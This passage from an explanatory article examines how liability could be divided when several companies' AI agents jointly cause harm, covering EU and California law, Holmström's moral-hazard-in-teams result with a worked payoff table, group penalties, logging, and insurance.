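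Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry at every handoff and to require that every agent have an identity traceable to its developer. Legislators would also have to choose a rule for dividing liability. One of her options is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. That would give victims somebody to sue, but Gabison and Xian warn that if only the coordinator is liable, nobody has a reason to improve the agents it coordinates.

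### Records, reports and defences in current law

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must record events automatically, and both parties must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must report a serious incident once it finds that its system caused the incident or that a causal link is reasonably likely, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. When several companies' agents interact, each provider may think that another's system is the more likely cause.

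These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which would not normally include a travel-booking agent. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 for systems like those that screen job applicants. An operator whose agent did harm in 2026 may therefore have had no duty under the Act to keep a log.

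The Act also does not decide who compensates a victim. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, contains similar tools and treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The directive covers only products that go on sale after that date and compensates only individuals, so if a company owned the shop in the earlier example, the company could not claim under it.

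California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and present evidence that others were at fault. Srinivasan complains that the law does not specify which of three companies loses the defence. Read literally, the law takes it away from all three, but does not settle how to divide the damages. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but as Yao notes, neither law settles how to allocate responsibility among users and developers.

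### Why sharing a loss weakens care

A rule for dividing losses also affects how careful people are beforehand. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a basic limit on such rules in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). His "agents" are people who work together, but his result can also be applied to companies that run AI agents.

Suppose companies A and B run agents that process orders together. Each company can spend $6,000 a month checking its own agent's work, which prevents $10,000 in losses. Their joint earnings are $40,000 if both check, $30,000 if one does and $20,000 if neither does. Each sees the total but not whether the other checked. The table shows what each company keeps after paying for its checks, first with an equal split and then with a penalty of $2,000 each whenever the total is below $40,000.

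| Who checks | A, equal split | B, equal split | A, with penalty | B, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| only A | $9,000 | $15,000 | $7,000 | $13,000 |
| neither | $10,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

With an equal split, B does better by skipping the check, whatever A does. The same is true of A, so neither checks and each ends up with $10,000 instead of $14,000.

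No other way of sharing the full earnings solves the problem. Checking is worthwhile for A only if its share falls by at least $6,000 when the total drops from $40,000 to $30,000. B's share must fall by at least $6,000 too, because nobody can see which of them skipped the check. Together, their shares would have to fall by at least $12,000, but the total falls by only $10,000.

If a check cost $4,000, an equal split would work in this example. Holmström's theorem rules out such cases by assuming that each party can adjust its care by any amount. At the most efficient level, the last dollar either company spends on care earns the pair exactly one dollar. To deter both companies from saving that dollar, each company's share would have to fall by a dollar when the total falls by only one dollar. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof, which covers any number of people and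 any rule that divides the whole total among them.

Dividing damages by market share has a related weakness. If X halves its agents' error rate but keeps the same share of sessions, it still pays half of every award, so its extra care benefits Y and Z as much as X.

### The group penalty and its drawbacks

The solution is to stop sharing everything. With the penalty in the table, B loses $1,000 by skipping the check if A is checking. Border describes a harsher version in which each member receives a fixed payment if the group reaches its target and nothing otherwise. The penalty works because it makes the group's total loss larger than the loss caused by the missing care.

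*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes several problems with this penalty. After a bad month, A and B would both prefer to cancel it and split the money, so they need an outsider to collect it. But the outsider then gains when they fail and may even help them fail. The penalty also does not guarantee that they take care. In the table, if A expects B to skip, A does better by skipping too ($8,000 instead of $7,000).

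Rasmusen shows that a group can do without the outsider by fining members at random and giving the money to the others. This works only if the members dislike risk enough or have enough to lose. Fining all but one randomly chosen member works in more situations than fining only one. Few people would accept either method for companies that may have done nothing wrong.

These models also leave out bad luck by assuming that when everyone takes care, the target is always met and nobody is penalized. Real agents fail even under careful operators, so in practice a group penalty would regularly punish groups in which everyone had done their job.

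### Group rules or individual attribution

Better information can also solve this problem. In *Joint Production in Teams*, Battaglini finds that a rule that shares out everything can almost always be made efficient if the outcome has enough separate measures. Two companies that each make one choice need at least three measures. The $30,000 total is only one, but a record of how many orders failed, at what stage and from what kind of error might be enough to tell the companies' contributions apart.

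Information about individual conduct helps even when it is unreliable. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, explains that an extra signal is valuable exactly when it adds information about what someone did, however noisy it is. Suppose A and B keep a log that sometimes reveals who skipped a check and never names the wrong company. A company that the log names bears the whole $10,000 loss, and otherwise the two split it. If the chance of being named is q, a company that skips while the other checks expects to lose

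$5,000 + q × $5,000.

This exceeds the $6,000 cost of checking once q is above 20%, so a log that misses most lapses can still restore the incentive to check. If the log always pointed to someone, it would have to be right more than 60% of the time, and the careful company would pay whenever the log was wrong. Several of the methods for reading logs identified the right agent more often than that, but mostly in accidental failures where nobody had tried to mislead them.

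Without such a log, a group rule hurts the careful party most. In the table, A pays for its checks, shares B's loss, and ends up with $7,000, compared with B's $13,000. Alternative liability is fairer because it applies only to parties already shown to have been careless, and each can still avoid liability by proving it did not cause the harm.

The chance to clear themselves also gives operators a reason to keep good records. A careless operator is better off without a log if the victim has to prove everything, but if the burden of proof moves to the operators, a careful one can use its log to get out of the case, as the DES maker did with its production dates. A pure group penalty gives no such reason, since everyone pays whatever the log shows, and it gives the members a shared interest in hiding the failure.

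Insurance makes victims more likely to be paid, including when the responsible operator has no money. Insurers have begun to sell policies for AI liability, and Yao suggests lower premiums for systems with good logs and safeguards. Without such conditions, insured operators would have less reason to be careful. Holmström's lecture suggests how to design a policy. In his example, precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much damage follows, so the customer should pay a fixed amount for any break-in and the insurer should pay for all the damage. An agent's operator can also limit the size of a loss, for instance with a spending cap, so it should probably pay a share of the loss in addition to the fixed amount.

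A marketplace could combine these approaches by requiring every operator, as a condition of entry, to identify itself, keep a log that others can check, and carry insurance or leave a deposit. Victims could then be paid even if an operator disappeared, which neither California decision can ensure. The cost would fall on careful operators too, and might keep small ones out. The marketplace might also increase its own liability, which Gabison and Xian expect to depend on how much control it exercises. A platform that monitors its agents closely could face more claims than one that does not, unless the law gives it some credit for the monitoring.
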